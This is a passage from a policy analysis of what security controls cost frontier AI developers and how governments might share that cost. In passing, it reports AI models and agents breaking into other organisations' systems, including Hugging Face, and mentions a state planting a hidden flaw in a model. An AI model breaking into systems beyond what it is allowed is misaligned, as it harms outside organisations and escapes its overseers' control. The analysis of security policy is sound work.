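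Automating repairs reduces the number of approvals, but people still need some access. *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley, 2022) explains that automated changes cannot cover every case, especially during an incident, so Google keeps a way to make manual ones. Confidential computing can also make it slower to diagnose why a training run has slowed down. In protected mode, NVIDIA disables detailed profiling of the accelerator's programs because the profiler could leak the protected data, which leaves engineers with less information.

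Restricting access also prevents some failures. Google estimated from a sample of its own incident reports that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13 per cent of the outages it examined. Czapiński and Wolafka add that the savings from those outages were significantly higher than Google's investment in adopting the system. They give no sums, and the estimate is Google's own, but this is the only evidence here that such controls can pay for themselves.

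The chance that an engineer's mistake will cause a major outage grows with the number of engineers who have dangerous access. If each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of making such a mistake, a team of 14 has less than a 1.4 per cent chance of at least one. A company with 100 such teams has 1,400 engineers with dangerous access and a chance of more than 75 per cent. Access rules may save a training cluster less than this suggests, because many of its failures come from broken hardware, which the rules cannot prevent.

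### Restricted research and fewer suppliers

Limiting who can read research may be the most burdensome control, and its burden is the least well quantified. Thiergart, lead author of the SL5 draft, argued in her talk *Security* (2025) that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes "would incur prohibitive productivity costs", but she offered no measurement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect that strict secrecy about methods would disrupt work, but they do not quantify the disruption.

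A rough calculation shows that even a mild restriction could be expensive. Suppose a developer would otherwise halve the computing power it needs every eight months, the rate RAND cites, and secrecy between its teams made this improvement 10 per cent slower. After a year, it would need 2^0.15, or about 1.11, times as much computing power as it would have needed without the restriction. On a $1 billion cluster, that is worth about $110 million a year, and the gap would keep growing. The 10 per cent is invented, and the eight-month figure describes the whole field, including much progress that a developer can read about in public. Still, the sum is large enough that a developer should probably restrict only its most valuable methods.

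The Indian Express, carrying Reuters' account, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff. Restrictions may also lead some researchers to leave because they can no longer see their colleagues' work, but these losses are hard to count.

There seems to be no usable estimate of what a developer gives up by avoiding risky suppliers. Nevo proposes that the US government catalogue alternative sources for AI components and analyse their performance and cost, which suggests that no good analysis exists yet. Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so SL5 will need other controls to compensate for foreign parts.

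### Whether security has to cost speed

In July 2023 Anthropic accepted that security can interfere with productivity but argued that there are "creative ways to ensure that its effects are limited". This was a prediction, because Anthropic was only beginning to introduce two-party control. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, is more pessimistic. He wrote in a post on X, quoted by The Indian Express, that the leaders of competing AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest national adversaries. Some other OpenAI staff had reached a similar conclusion after raising concerns with management.

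OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions show its security programme working. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI also announced that it was planning its next "internal security sprint", which is by nature temporary. The reply describes OpenAI's efforts but does not explain what it does when a control would delay a model.

The two views partly concern different controls. Anthropic was discussing two-party control, and the invented example supports its view, since two-party control with quick approvals takes up about 2 per cent of the researchers' working time. DePue's claim is more persuasive for the controls needed against foreign states, such as strict compartmentalisation or protected training, which could add weeks to a run while a competitor carries on.

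The companies' actions in 2026 do not fit DePue's claim perfectly. Anthropic started moving engineers in April, months before it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It later paused some of its training. OpenAI moved its engineers in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which fits the view that companies accept the burden of security mainly when an incident forces them to. Both companies, though, accepted some delay.

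Anthropic's position has moved closer to DePue's diagnosis. It now argues that security and alignment must mature faster than capabilities advance, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. A company that could secure its models cheaply by itself would have less need for its competitors to slow down too.

### Who should pay

Nevo gives two reasons why developers left to themselves will spend too little on security. First, they suffer only a fraction of the harm from a compromised model. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, for instance, the developer's profits in peacetime would not change. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that do not.

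Nevo's remedy is for the US government to fund research into tamper-resistant hardware, build small pilot facilities that run finished models, and then construct full-scale SL5 facilities that it would own and operate with private partners. The aim is to have the tools ready even if no one uses them immediately, which Nevo says would not in itself slow AI down. That is true of having the tools, but using them would still slow training and add waiting. A developer that used them alone would face the same disadvantage as before, so public funding only postpones the problem of competition.

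Common rules address that problem more directly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
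| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that sell to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Companies that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

The ratings are the judgement of Mitch and colleagues and include no monetary figures. The approaches rated most likely to make companies comply are also rated the most expensive for industry. The choice of approach depends mainly on how much harm a stolen or sabotaged model could do.

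In 2023 Anthropic suggested a middle route, in which the US government could require two-party control and secure development practices from the AI companies and cloud providers it buys from. Because most developers rent their computing from those providers, a purchasing rule could have a similar effect to broad regulation and work sooner. But it might not cover a developer's own approvals, since a cloud provider can comply while its customer lets one administrator copy the weights. Thiergart prefers rewards, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. These seem well chosen, because a developer that gets its next data centre running earlier recovers some of the time it loses to security.

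Common rules suit costs that grow with the size of the cluster, while public funding suits fixed costs. The loss from a 13 per cent slowdown is proportional to cluster size, so a rule that imposed it on all the covered companies would leave their ranking roughly unchanged, although foreign competitors might gain. The cost of building an approval system is mostly fixed. The $37.5 million in the example above is under 4 per cent of the cost of a cluster that takes $1 billion a year to run, but more than a third of the cost of one that takes $100 million. A uniform rule could therefore drive out small developers unless the government paid for shared tools.

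Mitch and colleagues recommend adjusting requirements to both a company's capacity and the risk it poses. These criteria can conflict. A small developer may be least able to afford the controls, but an insider who copies a dangerous model from it does as much harm as one who copies the same model from Google.
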